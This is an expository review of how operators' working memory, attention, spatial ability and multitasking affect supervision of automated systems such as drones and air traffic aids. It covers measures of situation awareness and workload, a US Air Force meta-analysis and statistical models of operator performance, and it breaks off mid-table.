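# Individual differences among operators of automated systems: ability, time pressure and interface design

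## Supervising automation, and how ability, understanding and workload are measured

Automated systems fly drones, screen luggage, sort radar contacts and recommend decisions, but in much of this work a person still watches the machine and steps in when needed. Human factors researchers, who study people working with technology, call this person the operator and the arrangement supervisory control. Operators differ in memory, control of attention, the ability to picture shapes and routes, and skill at handling several tasks together. These differences affect how well person and machine perform as a pair, yet researchers set them aside for a long time. Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human-technology interaction*, observed that researchers had generally assumed a motivated, average operator and had attributed variation between people to error, or to skill and experience.

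In a hypothetical case, an operator uses a map to supervise four drones and two uncrewed boats along a stretch of coast. A report of a missing kayaker comes in. The software picks drone 3, draws its route and starts a twelve-second countdown, after which it will send the drone unless the operator objects. Drone 5 is closer, but the operator half remembers a low-fuel warning for it from a minute ago, which would explain the choice. A rain squall is also near drone 3's route, and it is unclear whether the software has taken it into account.

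The operator uses several abilities at once in those twelve seconds. Working memory capacity is how much a person can hold in mind while processing other information. Here, the operator must remember the fuel warning while comparing two routes. Attention control is the ability to keep attention on what matters and to shift it when needed, for instance away from a flashing but trivial alert. Spatial ability, the ability to picture and mentally transform shapes, layouts and positions, helps the operator judge whether the route will cross the squall. Multitasking ability is how little a person's performance suffers when they do several tasks together, and the operator needs it because the other five vehicles must still be watched.

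The operator also needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Comprehension, the middle level, is the step from knowing that drone 5 had a warning to understanding that the warning is why the software passed it over. An interface can help with that step. Its transparency is how far it shows what the automation is doing, why, and how sure it is. Engineers sometimes use "transparency" for the opposite quality, as when a remote control works so smoothly that the user forgets the machine is there. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this second meaning "seeing-through" and the first, which is the one relevant here, "seeing-into".

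Laboratory versions of the scene are simpler. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates worked through 150 missions. Each mission showed a map, a search area and two vehicles with their projected routes, and participants chose the vehicle better suited to it. The version in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* includes an automated adviser, the Recommender, which displays its choice in a separate window.

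### What the automation does, and how it fails

The Recommender is decision automation, which recommends or selects an action. The projected routes on the map are information automation, which gathers, filters or ranks information and leaves the decision to the operator. One screen can include both, and experimenters can switch them on and off separately. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues did this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, where they varied the extra information on the display and whether a recommendation appeared.

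The distinction comes from a finer scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The machine can take over a little or a lot of each stage. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies a ten-point scale to the last two stages. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the robot proposes an alternative, which the human is free to ignore. At level 6 the robot gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, as it does for the operator with the twelve-second countdown. At level 10 it decides and acts alone.

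Degree of automation combines stage and level, and describes how much of the work, from sensing to acting, the machine takes over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation in the same air traffic control simulation. The 204 participants, undergraduates in Western Australia, looked for pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly avoid a conflict, and the student judged which ones needed action. For the other half, the software resolved the conflict itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups the software missed the same six conflicts out of 30, and students with the lower degree of automation were faster to step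 in when that happened. The result fits a pattern that an earlier meta-analysis found across many studies, known as the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder the fall). As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload drops, but awareness and recovery from failures get worse. Griffiths and colleagues note that there are exceptions in the literature.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is correct, which was 24 out of 30, or 80%, in that experiment. It does not distinguish between two kinds of error. Automation can miss an event, such as two aircraft converging, or raise a false alarm by signalling an event that is not there. In a report for the US Air Force, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) define reliance as taking no action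 while the system is silent or indicates that all is normal, and compliance as responding when it signals. An operator who relies too readily will fail to act when the automation misses an event, and one who complies too readily will act on false alarms. Overreliance, in the broad sense of following automated advice when it is wrong, covers both, since silence implies that nothing needs doing. All six failures in the air traffic experiment were misses, so it provides little evidence of how the same students would have handled false alarms.

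### Testing what operators bring to the task

Most ability tests in this literature are short computer or paper exercises that don't resemble control-room work. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report giving 24 of them to 255 students in Texas and describe what test-takers do in each one.

Operation span is a standard test of working memory capacity. The test-taker sees a sum with a proposed answer, such as (3 × 4) − 2 = 10, and decides whether the answer is correct. Then a letter appears. After three to seven rounds, the test-taker must recall the letters in order. The sums are meant to prevent silent rehearsal, so the score (out of 50 in this version) reflects how much a person can remember while doing another task.

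The antisaccade task tests attention control. A flash appears on one side of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then a letter, O or Q, appears on the opposite side for 100 milliseconds before a mask covers it. People are inclined to look at the flash, and anyone who does will probably miss the letter. The score is the proportion of letters named correctly over 60 trials. The average in Texas was 69%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

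Brady and colleagues name the cube comparison test as one of the most common tests of spatial ability. Each item shows drawings of two cubes with letters or symbols on the visible faces, and no symbol appears twice on the same cube. The test-taker mentally rotates one cube and decides whether both drawings could show the same cube. In the paper folding test, which Robison and colleagues used, the test-taker works out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet. Other tests are closer to the job. In a terrain test that the US Navy is evaluating for choosing pilots, the candidate compares a north-up map with a rotated view from a vehicle and works out the direction of travel. Brady and colleagues warn that researchers use "spatial ability" loosely for a range of visual skills, so two studies that share the term may have tested different things. French, Ekstrom and Price (1963),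 in *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors*, distributed their older paper tests for research only and advised against using them for counselling or other operational purposes.

Multitasking ability has no standard test. One program, SynWin, has people do a memory search, arithmetic, a visual monitoring task and a listening task at the same time. Unless researchers also measure each task alone, they can't tell how much of a raw score reflects skill at a task such as arithmetic and how much reflects the ability to do it alongside the others.

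Some experiments replace the attention test with a questionnaire, which is quicker. The Attentional Control Scale has 20 statements, such as "I can quickly shift from one task to another", each with four possible answers from "almost never" to "always" (*Investigating the role of executive attentional control to self-harm*). It is doubtful that the scale measures attention control. Khodami, Battaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency*, gave it to 143 people who also took an online reaction-time test of attention, and found no significant correlation between the two. They cite a meta-analysis that came to the same conclusion. The reaction-time test may be partly responsible, because its scores come from subtracting one average from another, which tends to magnify noise. Still, it is safest to read a finding about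 "attention control" from this questionnaire as a finding about how people see their own attention.

Noise affects every test, and it matters for reading the experiments. Robison and colleagues repeated their whole battery after two weeks. First and second scores correlated at 0.57 for operation span, 0.59 for antisaccade and 0.78 for paper folding. In classical test theory, the correlation that an experimenter can expect to observe is

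observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Suppose working memory truly correlates 0.50 with performance at a drone console, and the console score contains no measurement error. If the working memory test has a reliability of 0.57, the experimenter should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.38. An experiment that gives one short test per ability will therefore tend to understate how strongly that ability is related to performance. Combining several tests improves reliability. When Robison and colleagues pooled three tests for each ability, the retest correlation rose to 0.78 for working memory and 0.89 for spatial ability. They also attributed only about 3% of the variation in scores to a person's state on the day, so low scores are hard to dismiss as the result of a bad day.

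A second difficulty is that these abilities overlap. In the same data, spatial ability correlated 0.52 with working memory, 0.66 with attention control and 0.84 with fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through new problems. An experimenter who gives only a spatial test and finds that high scorers supervise drones better cannot tell whether spatial ability or a correlated ability explains the result. Brady and colleagues also pooled the correlations between such abilities and performance with automation, but the studies they used often measured only one ability.

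### Measuring understanding

Performance alone is a poor guide to what an operator understands. An operator can approve a good recommendation without understanding the situation, or understand the problem fully but act too late. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so the two need separate measures.

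The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at each of the three levels. The drone operator might be asked which vehicle has a fuel warning, why the software passed over drone 5 and which vehicle will reach the squall first. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends that the first freeze come no earlier than three minutes into a trial and that later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last at most two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. The review also recommends keeping the scores for the three levels separate.

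The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay in view. Operators may put off a question until a convenient moment. The experimenter records the accuracy of each answer and also its speed, because an operator who knows where to look answers quickly. The questions take some work to write. In *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, the researchers first broke the controllers' job into steps and then sorted the steps by level of awareness, so that the questions would cover perceiving, understanding and predicting.

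SAGAT looks stronger so far. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that it detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM's questions hurt performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT. But these counts come from Endsley's own reviews and depend on the assumption that the expected differences were real. Critics also object that stopping the action to ask pointed questions may change the awareness being measured, because people can infer from a question what they should have noticed.

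SAGAT may pose a problem for research on individual differences because it blanks the screen, so a person with a large working memory might answer better by remembering more of the display, without understanding it better. Endsley looked for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory across studies and found no support for one, but a study that sets out to relate the two should still check for it. SPAM avoids the memory problem, but its scores partly reflect workload because operators answer when they have a moment to spare, and people who are good at multitasking have more such moments. SAGAT is also awkward to use in time-pressured tasks, since a freeze interrupts the time pressure that makes them difficult.

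The easiest alternative is to ask people how aware they felt. Their answers seldom agree with the results of either technique and seem mainly to reflect confidence, which rises after a success whether or not the person understood the situation.

### Measuring workload

Task load is the amount of work a task presents, such as six vehicles and one countdown, and it is the same for every operator. Workload is the mental demand this places on a particular operator. It may differ greatly between two people at the same console, and it should differ if ability affects how demanding the task is.

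Researchers mostly ask. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, measures workload despite its name. After a trial the operator rates it on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took
- physical demand: how much bodily effort it took
- temporal demand: how hurried the pace felt
- performance: how successful the operator believes the result was
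- effort: how hard the operator had to work to reach it
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged the operator felt

In the original procedure, the operator also compares the six scales in pairs, and these choices determine each scale's weight in the total. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average. The average can hide changes in individual scales, because a redesigned display may lower temporal demand and raise mental demand but leave the total unchanged. A rating after the trial also hides how workload varied over time, so ten dull minutes and one frantic minute come out as a moderate score. People also use the scales differently, so one person may rate a workload 60 and another may rate the same workload 40.

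Griffiths and colleagues dealt with the last two problems by pausing their air traffic task every three minutes for quick ratings from 1 to 10 and comparing each student's ratings with that student's own average. When students reported more workload than usual for them, they then caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed. An earlier experiment by the same group found no such effect, so the link is tentative.

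A secondary task measures workload without asking operators to rate it. For example, an operator supervising vehicles might also press a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The method assumes that the operator puts the main task first, which some people do more consistently than others, and the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure. The results are also hard to interpret in studies of ability, since strong multitaskers will look less loaded partly because they are good at responding to tones while doing something else.

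Eye tracking continuously records where people look, for how long and in what order, without interrupting their work. It shows what an operator looked at better than what the operator understood, so it mainly measures perception, the first level of awareness. In one review, four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a close variant found a significant correlation on at least one eye measure. Pupil size tends to grow with mental effort, and researchers use it to follow workload from moment to moment. Pupils also respond to light and emotion, so a brighter display can shrink them even when workload hasn't changed. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in a chapter on assessing pilots, describe measures developed from SAGAT, NASA-TLX and physiological recording. Using these measures together makes sense because they are prone to different errors.

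### Time pressure and task load

Time pressure means having less time than the task would normally take, because of a deadline or the pace of events. It is easy to confuse with task load, and many experiments that seem to be about time pressure vary only task load.

Adding vehicles raises task load. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones fairly manageable and had more trouble with more than six, largely because the aircraft interact. Three aircraft form 3 pairs that could get in each other's way, and six form 15. If the scenario runs at a fixed pace, more drones also leave less time for each, so time pressure rises along with task load and their effects can't be separated.

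The clean way to vary time pressure is to keep the task the same and shorten the time allowed. How much pressure a time limit creates depends on how long the task normally takes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same face when nobody hurries them. A two-second limit therefore puts them under real pressure, while a ten-second limit would create hardly any. In earlier work that the paper cites, accuracy was significantly lower with a two-second limit than with eight or ten seconds.

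Time pressure and task difficulty can have different effects. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* reports an experiment that varied the two separately. Both changed how long the missions took and how much workload people reported, but only time pressure changed the rate of errors on the touchscreen. The benefit of an ability may also depend on whether time pressure or difficulty increases. A large working memory plainly helps when there are more things to remember, but that doesn't show it helps someone who has the same things to remember and half the time.

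### When a change helps some operators more than others

The ability gap is the difference in performance between operators who score high on an ability test and those who score low. Changing the automation or the display can narrow this gap, widen it or leave it unchanged.

A new design may help all operators equally, leaving the gap between those of high and low ability unchanged. The gap may narrow, most plausibly because the design takes over a task that used to depend on the operator's ability. If the map shows the fuel warning next to drone 5, the operator no longer has to remember it, and people with small working memories benefit most. Or the gap may widen, because using the new design itself takes ability. A paragraph explaining the software's choice is little help to someone who cannot both read it and watch the squall within twelve seconds. Experiments with redesigned displays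 look for these patterns, but the averages they report across all operators cannot reveal them. A narrower gap also doesn't guarantee a better design, because the gap can narrow when the strongest operators get worse.

Whether a new display helps low scorers more than high scorers can depend on whether the gain is measured in seconds or as a percentage. Suppose low scorers take 200 seconds to finish a task with the old display and high scorers take 100, and that these times fall to 150 and 75 with the new one. Low scorers save 50 seconds and high scorers save 25, but both groups' times fall by 25%.

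| Measure of the gap | Old display | New display | Verdict |
|--|--|--|--|
| Difference in seconds | 200 − 100 = 100 | 150 − 75 = 75 | Narrows |
| Ratio of times | 200 ÷ 100 = 2 | 150 ÷ 75 = 2 | No change |
| Difference in tasks per hour | 36 − 18 = 18 | 48 − 24 = 24 | Widens |

All three rows describe the same four numbers. Both groups cut their times by a quarter, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the difference in seconds shrinks because a quarter of 200 is more than a quarter of 100. Accuracy scores work in much the same way. If errors fall from 30% to 15% in one group and from 5% to 2.5% in the other, both groups have halved their errors, and the gap between them has also halved, from 25 percentage points to 12.5.

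Some results hold on any scale. If the low scorers had improved from 200 seconds to 150 while the high scorers stayed at 100, the gap would have narrowed in seconds, as a ratio and in tasks per hour. When both groups improve, the sensible scale is the one that reflects what matters in the job, which under time pressure is often whether the operator finishes before the deadline. With 160 seconds available, a typical low scorer fails with the old display but succeeds with the new one, and the gap disappears. With 90 seconds, both groups fail with the old display and only the high scorers succeed with the new one, so the same improvement creates a gap.

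## How strongly abilities predict performance: pooled results from a US Air Force review

As automation spread, the US Air Force began to doubt that its aptitude tests for recruits covered everything the changed jobs would require. Brady and colleagues, from the Air Force Research Laboratory and a contractor, studied this between 2018 and 2020. They expected airmen to do less by hand and to spend more time watching automated systems, often several at once. Choosing the right people for this work could improve performance, cut training costs and keep qualified staff in the service. But the evidence came from human factors experiments with small samples and varying results, so they ran a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate.

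### Choosing and pooling the studies

A study counted towards the main result if it measured at least one relevant characteristic of the operators and their performance on a task with help from automation. The team excluded drone studies in which participants steered the aircraft themselves.

Many experimenters had given personality questionnaires without reporting how the scores correlated with performance. The team calculated some of these correlations from other published statistics and got others from the experimenters. Researchers are more likely to report a correlation when it is statistically significant, so an average of only the reported correlations will tend to be too high.

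The pooled figure is an average in which larger studies count for more:

pooled correlation = sum of (participants × correlation) ÷ total participants

Suppose one experiment with 20 people finds a correlation of 0.60 and another with 80 people finds 0.30. The plain average is 0.45, but the average weighted by number of people is 0.36. When a study reported several correlations from the same people, the team merged them into one. They also used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs between studies because the participants and tasks differ. The result therefore estimates the average of these true correlations, and the correlation in any particular control room could be well above or below it.

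Spatial ability had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.52. Working memory capacity followed at 0.43 and attention control at 0.33.

### What the correlations mean

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in performance (how much operators differ) that is associated with differences in the ability. For working memory, this is 0.43², or about 18%. It is 27% for spatial ability and 11% for attention control. Most of the variation between operators therefore has other sources, such as experience, motivation, luck and measurement error.

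A share of variance can make a useful test look feeble, so it helps to look at the expected scores as well. If the relationship is a straight line,

expected performance = correlation × ability

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average; in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people fall within one of it.) An operator one standard deviation above average in working memory should perform 0.43 standard deviations above average, and one the same distance below average should perform 0.43 below. The ability gap between them is 0.86 standard deviations.

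If operators at a console handle 70 out of 100 alerts correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the high scorer should handle about 74 and the low scorer about 66. Individuals will vary widely around those figures. If scores follow a bell curve, the high scorer will beat the low scorer about three times in four. That would be valuable to an organisation choosing hundreds of operators, but it is a weak basis for judging one applicant.

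It would be a mistake to add up the three shares of variance and conclude that the abilities together explain 56%, because the abilities overlap. If spatial ability and working memory correlated 0.52 among the operators in the Air Force review, as they did among Robison and colleagues' students, the two together would explain

(0.52² + 0.43² − 2 × 0.52 × 0.43 × 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52²) ≈ 0.31

or 31% of the variance. Working memory would add only three or four percentage points to the 27% that spatial ability explains alone. This is a rough illustration, since it mixes figures from different people, and working memory would add more if the overlap were smaller. Still, an employer who already gives a good spatial test may gain much less from a working memory test than 0.43 suggests.

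### Monitoring, multitasking and personality

Brady and colleagues also pooled studies of monitoring (watching for rare and unpredictable events over a long period) and multitasking, whether or not the studies involved automation. They expected these two activities to fill more of an operator's day. The table compares the results for both with those for performance with automation.

| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
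|--|--|--|--|
| Fluid intelligence | No qualifying studies | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Working memory capacity | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Fluid intelligence was the best predictor of both activities. However, *Strategic predictors of performance in a divided attention task* and Brady and colleagues both cite a multitasking experiment by König, Bühner and Mürling in which working memory was the most important predictor. The two results may be compatible. A pooled correlation measures how well each ability predicts performance on its own, while an experiment that measures several abilities in the same people can show which one still predicts performance when the others are held constant. Fluid intelligence and working memory overlap so much that their order could easily change between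 the two methods.

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and self-disciplined, was associated with better monitoring but slightly worse multitasking. It accounted for only about half of one percent of the variance in multitasking, but the correlation was negative in every study pooled. Brady and colleagues suspect that careful people attend to details at the expense of other tasks, and prefer to do the work themselves rather than leave it to the machine. They cite Lin's (2017) doctoral dissertation on simulated control of several drones, in which more conscientious participants relied less on the automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks under high workload.

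The estimate of 0.26 for conscientiousness and performance with automation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.08 to 0.42. For extraversion, the estimate is near zero and the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.36, so outgoing people could perform much better than others, much worse or about the same.

People who played more video games performed better with automation, with a correlation of 0.30, but it is unclear whether gaming develops the relevant skills or attracts people who already have them. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* says gaming has frequently been shown to improve cognitive functions. Brady and colleagues are rightly more sceptical. They note that a widely cited early paper compared heavy players with people who never played, which cannot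 establish cause, and that a 2018 meta-analysis by Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet found no evidence that playing games changes cognitive ability.

Brady and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which would mean that easily bored people make better operators. Yet their explanation, that it is difficult to stay alert through long periods of monitoring, implies the opposite. The sign may be a misprint, or some studies may have scored the scale in reverse. The figure is best ignored until someone establishes which.

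### Weaknesses in the evidence

Small experiments give very imprecise correlations. With 30 participants, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.68. Pooling studies improves precision, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when small studies with weak results stay unpublished. A correlation from 30 participants has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so if significant results were more likely to be published, the average published correlation would be sizeable even if the true relationship were weak. Brady and colleagues reduced this bias by obtaining unreported correlations, but they describe no test for it.

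Measurement error biases the results in the opposite direction. The team describes no correction for unreliable tests, so the true relationships could be stronger than the pooled figures. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large they are.

Brady and colleagues group attention control with the cognitive abilities, but its correlation of 0.33 comes from questionnaires. Given what Khodami and colleagues found about such ratings, the correlation may reflect confidence or an accurate sense of one's general competence. Such questionnaires are also risky to use in hiring, because applicants can see which answers look good. Coyne and colleagues (2025) report that the US Navy's selection battery for aviators tests attention through performance instead.

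Researchers use "spatial ability" loosely, so we can't tell from the average of 0.52 which visual skill matters. The average may also depend on the tasks researchers chose, because finding targets and editing routes on a map are visual. Brady and colleagues suggest that the link may be weaker in work without a visual element.

There is better evidence that one spatial test, the direction orientation test, predicts success in military aviation. In a separate paper on aviation selection, Coyne and colleagues describe an Air Force validation of the test with just under 1,000 student pilots. Both speed and accuracy correlated with training grades and with dropping out. The sample is far larger than in most automation experiments, and the outcomes come from actual pilot training, but learning to fly differs from supervising automation.

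The review found no qualifying studies of general mental ability or fluid intelligence, which is its most serious gap for the Air Force's purpose. General ability is one of the best predictors of performance in almost any job, with correlations of 0.40 or higher in earlier meta-analyses after correcting for measurement problems. It is also closely related to working memory. The 0.43 correlation for working memory could therefore mostly reflect general ability, which military entrance tests already cover. To find out, researchers would need to measure both in the same operators and check whether working memory still predicts performance among people of equal general ability.

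Brady and colleagues nonetheless conclude that working memory may be especially useful for selection. The evidence supports trying working memory tests, but it is too limited to set a pass mark. Two years later, a review titled *Participant Characteristics in Human-in-the-Loop Studies with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles including Aircraft* (2022) still described the characteristics that a supervisor of several vehicles should have as unclear. A test closer to the work itself may also predict performance better than a general ability test. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, examined whether skill at finding aircraft conflicts manually predicts how well people step in when the automation fails.

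### Why a correlation doesn't show who benefits from automation

The correlation of 0.43 shows that people with larger working memories perform better while using automation. It doesn't show that they benefit more from it, because they might have been just as far ahead, or further, without it.

On the imaginary console above, low scorers on a working memory test handled 66 of 100 alerts with automation, and high scorers handled 74. Here are three ways the same people might have performed without automation.

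| Case | Low scorers, without → with | High scorers, without → with | Who gains more |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | 56 → 66 | 64 → 74 | Neither: both gain 10 |
| B | 46 → 66 | 64 → 74 | Low scorers, by 10 |
| C | 62 → 66 | 64 → 74 | High scorers, by 6 |

A study that tests everyone with the automation switched on measures only the 66 and the 74, so it would find the same correlation in all three cases, even though the automation more than halves the ability gap in case B and quadruples it in case C.

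Researchers separate these possibilities with an equation:

performance = a + b × ability + c × automation + d × (ability × automation)

Automation is coded 0 when off and 1 when on. The coefficient b is the advantage that each extra unit of ability gives without automation, and c is the benefit of automation to a person of average ability. The interaction, d, is zero in case A, negative in case B and positive in case C. With automation on, each extra unit of ability adds b + d to performance, so a study of only assisted operators can estimate that sum but not b and d separately.

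The sum may be enough for hiring, since an employer who will use the automation anyway wants people who perform well with it. A designer who wants to know whether a new aid will help weaker operators catch up needs d, and estimating d requires an experiment that measures performance with and without the aid.

Comparing two correlations can mislead. Suppose each standard deviation of working memory goes with 4.3 more alerts, with or without the automation, but the automation prevents random slips and so reduces the standard deviation of performance from 10 alerts to 8. The correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.54, although the difference in alerts hasn't changed. Comparing the slopes, meaning the number of extra alerts per unit of ability, is safer.

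Sample size is a further obstacle. In *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, 65 people took a paper test of mental rotation. Their scores correlated 0.32 with later accuracy on sonar problems that required a shift of perspective. Among the 38 who trained with the help of a visual overlay, scores correlated 0.20 with accuracy during training, which was not significant. The researchers had predicted a weaker correlation if the overlay reduced the need for spatial ability. But with 38 people, the result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.13 to 0.49, a range that includes 0.32. The two figures also come from different phases of the experiment. Even with two separate groups of 38, a correlation of 0.43 in one group would have to fall to about zero in the other for the difference to be significant.

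*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) reports an air traffic control simulation designed to test whether multitasking ability changes how much imperfect automation helps performance when it is right and harms it when it is wrong. These effects need to be measured separately because an overall score combines them. An ability could make no difference when operators follow good advice but a large difference when they have to notice bad advice. Brady and colleagues had too few studies to check whether their correlations depended on the automation's reliability.

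## Air defence with several drones: working memory and rising task load

Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the four-stage scheme of automation, also studied why some people supervise drones better than others. His group at George Mason University in Virginia ran a simulated air defence task and compared participants' performance with their scores on working memory tests. The researchers also varied the operator's task load, the quality of the automated messages and whether a second person shared the work. This let them examine when working memory matters, which they could not have learned from a single pooled correlation.

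### The operator's job

The operator supervises several drones, keeps track of where enemy targets are and makes sure they are engaged. An automated aid sends text messages to a chat window, which competes for attention with the rest of the display. In some experiments, the messages support the operator's decisions. In others, the aid engages targets itself and uses the messages to report its actions, which is a higher degree of automation. The researchers raised task load in some scenarios by giving operators more to deal with.

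When a message gives an enemy's position, the operator has to remember it while looking back from the chat window to the drones, and a second message may arrive before they have acted on the first. An operation span test is similar because people have to remember letters while checking sums. People with a larger working memory would therefore plausibly cope better, especially when there are many targets or when some messages are wrong and need checking.

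### Memory, load and the quality of messages

Ewart de Visser, Tyler Shaw, Amira Mohamed-Ameen and Parasuraman gave an early report in a 2010 conference paper subtitled *Individual Differences in Working Memory Count*. Brady and colleagues list it among the studies in which working memory predicted performance with automation. A fuller analysis, *Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014), used data from people who each supervised several drones alone. Task load and message quality both affected performance, and the size of these effects depended on the operator's working memory capacity. All four researchers from the 2010 paper also worked on the 2014 analysis, and the two papers share a subject, so it is safer to treat them as one line of evidence than as two independent confirmations.

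The group's Human-Automation Interaction Lab describes working memory as a "strong mediator" of the effects of load and message reliability. In statistics, a mediator is a link in a causal chain, so task load would have to change working memory capacity, which would then change performance. A stable capacity can't be a mediator of load, because it is the same in quiet and busy scenarios. Ahmed and colleagues' description fits a moderator, a characteristic that changes how strongly something else affects the outcome. A moderator corresponds to the interaction term in the equation for ability and automation.

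An equation with imaginary numbers shows what such an effect could look like:

score = 80 − 15 × load + 3 × memory + 5 × (load × memory)

The score is the percentage of targets that the operator stops. Load is 0 in the quiet scenario and 1 in the busy one, and working memory is measured in standard deviations from the average. In the quiet scenario, an operator one standard deviation above average scores 83, and an operator one standard deviation below scores 77. In the busy scenario, they score 73 and 57. The extra load lowers the first operator's score by 10 points and the second's by 20, so the gap between them grows from 6 points to 16.

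The gap can also appear to grow because the quiet scenario is too easy. If almost everyone stops nearly all the targets, people with large working memories cannot show an advantage there. Their lead then appears only in the busy scenario, though it may have existed in both. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether scores in the quiet scenario bunch near the maximum.

The experimenters varied the amount of work but did not set and then shorten a deadline for each decision. Extra targets also leave less time for each, so a benefit of working memory in the busy version could come from having more to remember or less time. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, made events more frequent in a multi-drone task, which also combines higher workload with less time. The air defence results are therefore relevant to operators with more to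 track, but they are weak evidence about operators who have the usual number of targets and half the usual time.

### Three ways to predict an operator's performance

To help designers predict how future operators would perform, Ahmed and colleagues compared three statistical methods that link working memory and the expected operating conditions to performance.

The simplest method is linear regression, as in the imaginary equation above. The analyst starts with each participant's memory score, the conditions they worked in and their results. A computer then finds the coefficients (the 80, −15, 3 and 5) that minimise the total squared difference between predicted and actual results. To predict a new operator's performance, the analyst enters that person's memory score and the planned conditions. The analyst can add message quality to the equation in the same way as load, with its own interaction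 with memory.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend linear models for conditions close to those in the experiment, but a straight line becomes unreliable further away. Suppose the quiet scenario had 10 targets and the busy one 20, so that the average score fell by 15 points for 10 extra targets. Extending the line would predict that the average operator stops no targets when there are about 63, and a negative number beyond that. A real operator might cope well with 25 targets and then do much worse at 30. An experiment with only two levels of load can't reveal such a sharp drop, because a straight line fits any two points.

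A Gaussian process lets the analyst fit data without first choosing a straight line or any other fixed shape. *Gaussian Processes*, an introduction to the method, explains that it starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and tracks uncertainty throughout the calculation. The analyst first specifies how strongly results in two sets of conditions should correlate, with a high correlation for similar conditions and one near zero for very different conditions. The data then rule out curves that pass far from the observed results, and the remaining curves give the prediction for new conditions.

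With a single, perfectly measured result, the calculation is short:

prediction = average + r × (observed score − average)

uncertainty = standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

Here r is the assumed correlation between the tested conditions and the new ones. Suppose scores average 70 across all conditions, with a standard deviation of 10, and operators scored 80 in the one scenario tested. The prediction for a similar scenario, with r = 0.9, is 79 with an uncertainty of about 4 points. The prediction for a very different one, with r = 0.2, is 72 with an uncertainty of almost 10. Linear regression can also produce a margin of error, but calculates it on the assumption that the straight line is correct.

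The Human-Automation Interaction Lab suggests using Gaussian processes to predict performance with more vehicles than anyone has tested. In the example, predictions far from the data move back towards the overall average, and their uncertainty becomes nearly as large as it was before the experiment. That uncertainty is a useful warning to a designer who plans to double the number of drones, but the prediction doesn't replace a test with that number.

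### Running a Bayesian network backwards

The third method, a Bayesian network, represents each variable as a point, with arrows to the variables it influences. Here, arrows could run from task load, message quality and working memory to performance. The analyst can divide each variable into categories and estimate from the data how likely each level of performance is for every combination of the other three. The table below uses invented probabilities that an operator stops enough targets to meet a required standard.

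| Conditions | High working memory | Low working memory |
|--|--|--|
| Low load, good messages | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Low load, poor messages | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| High load, good messages | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| High load, poor messages | 0.60 | 0.20 |

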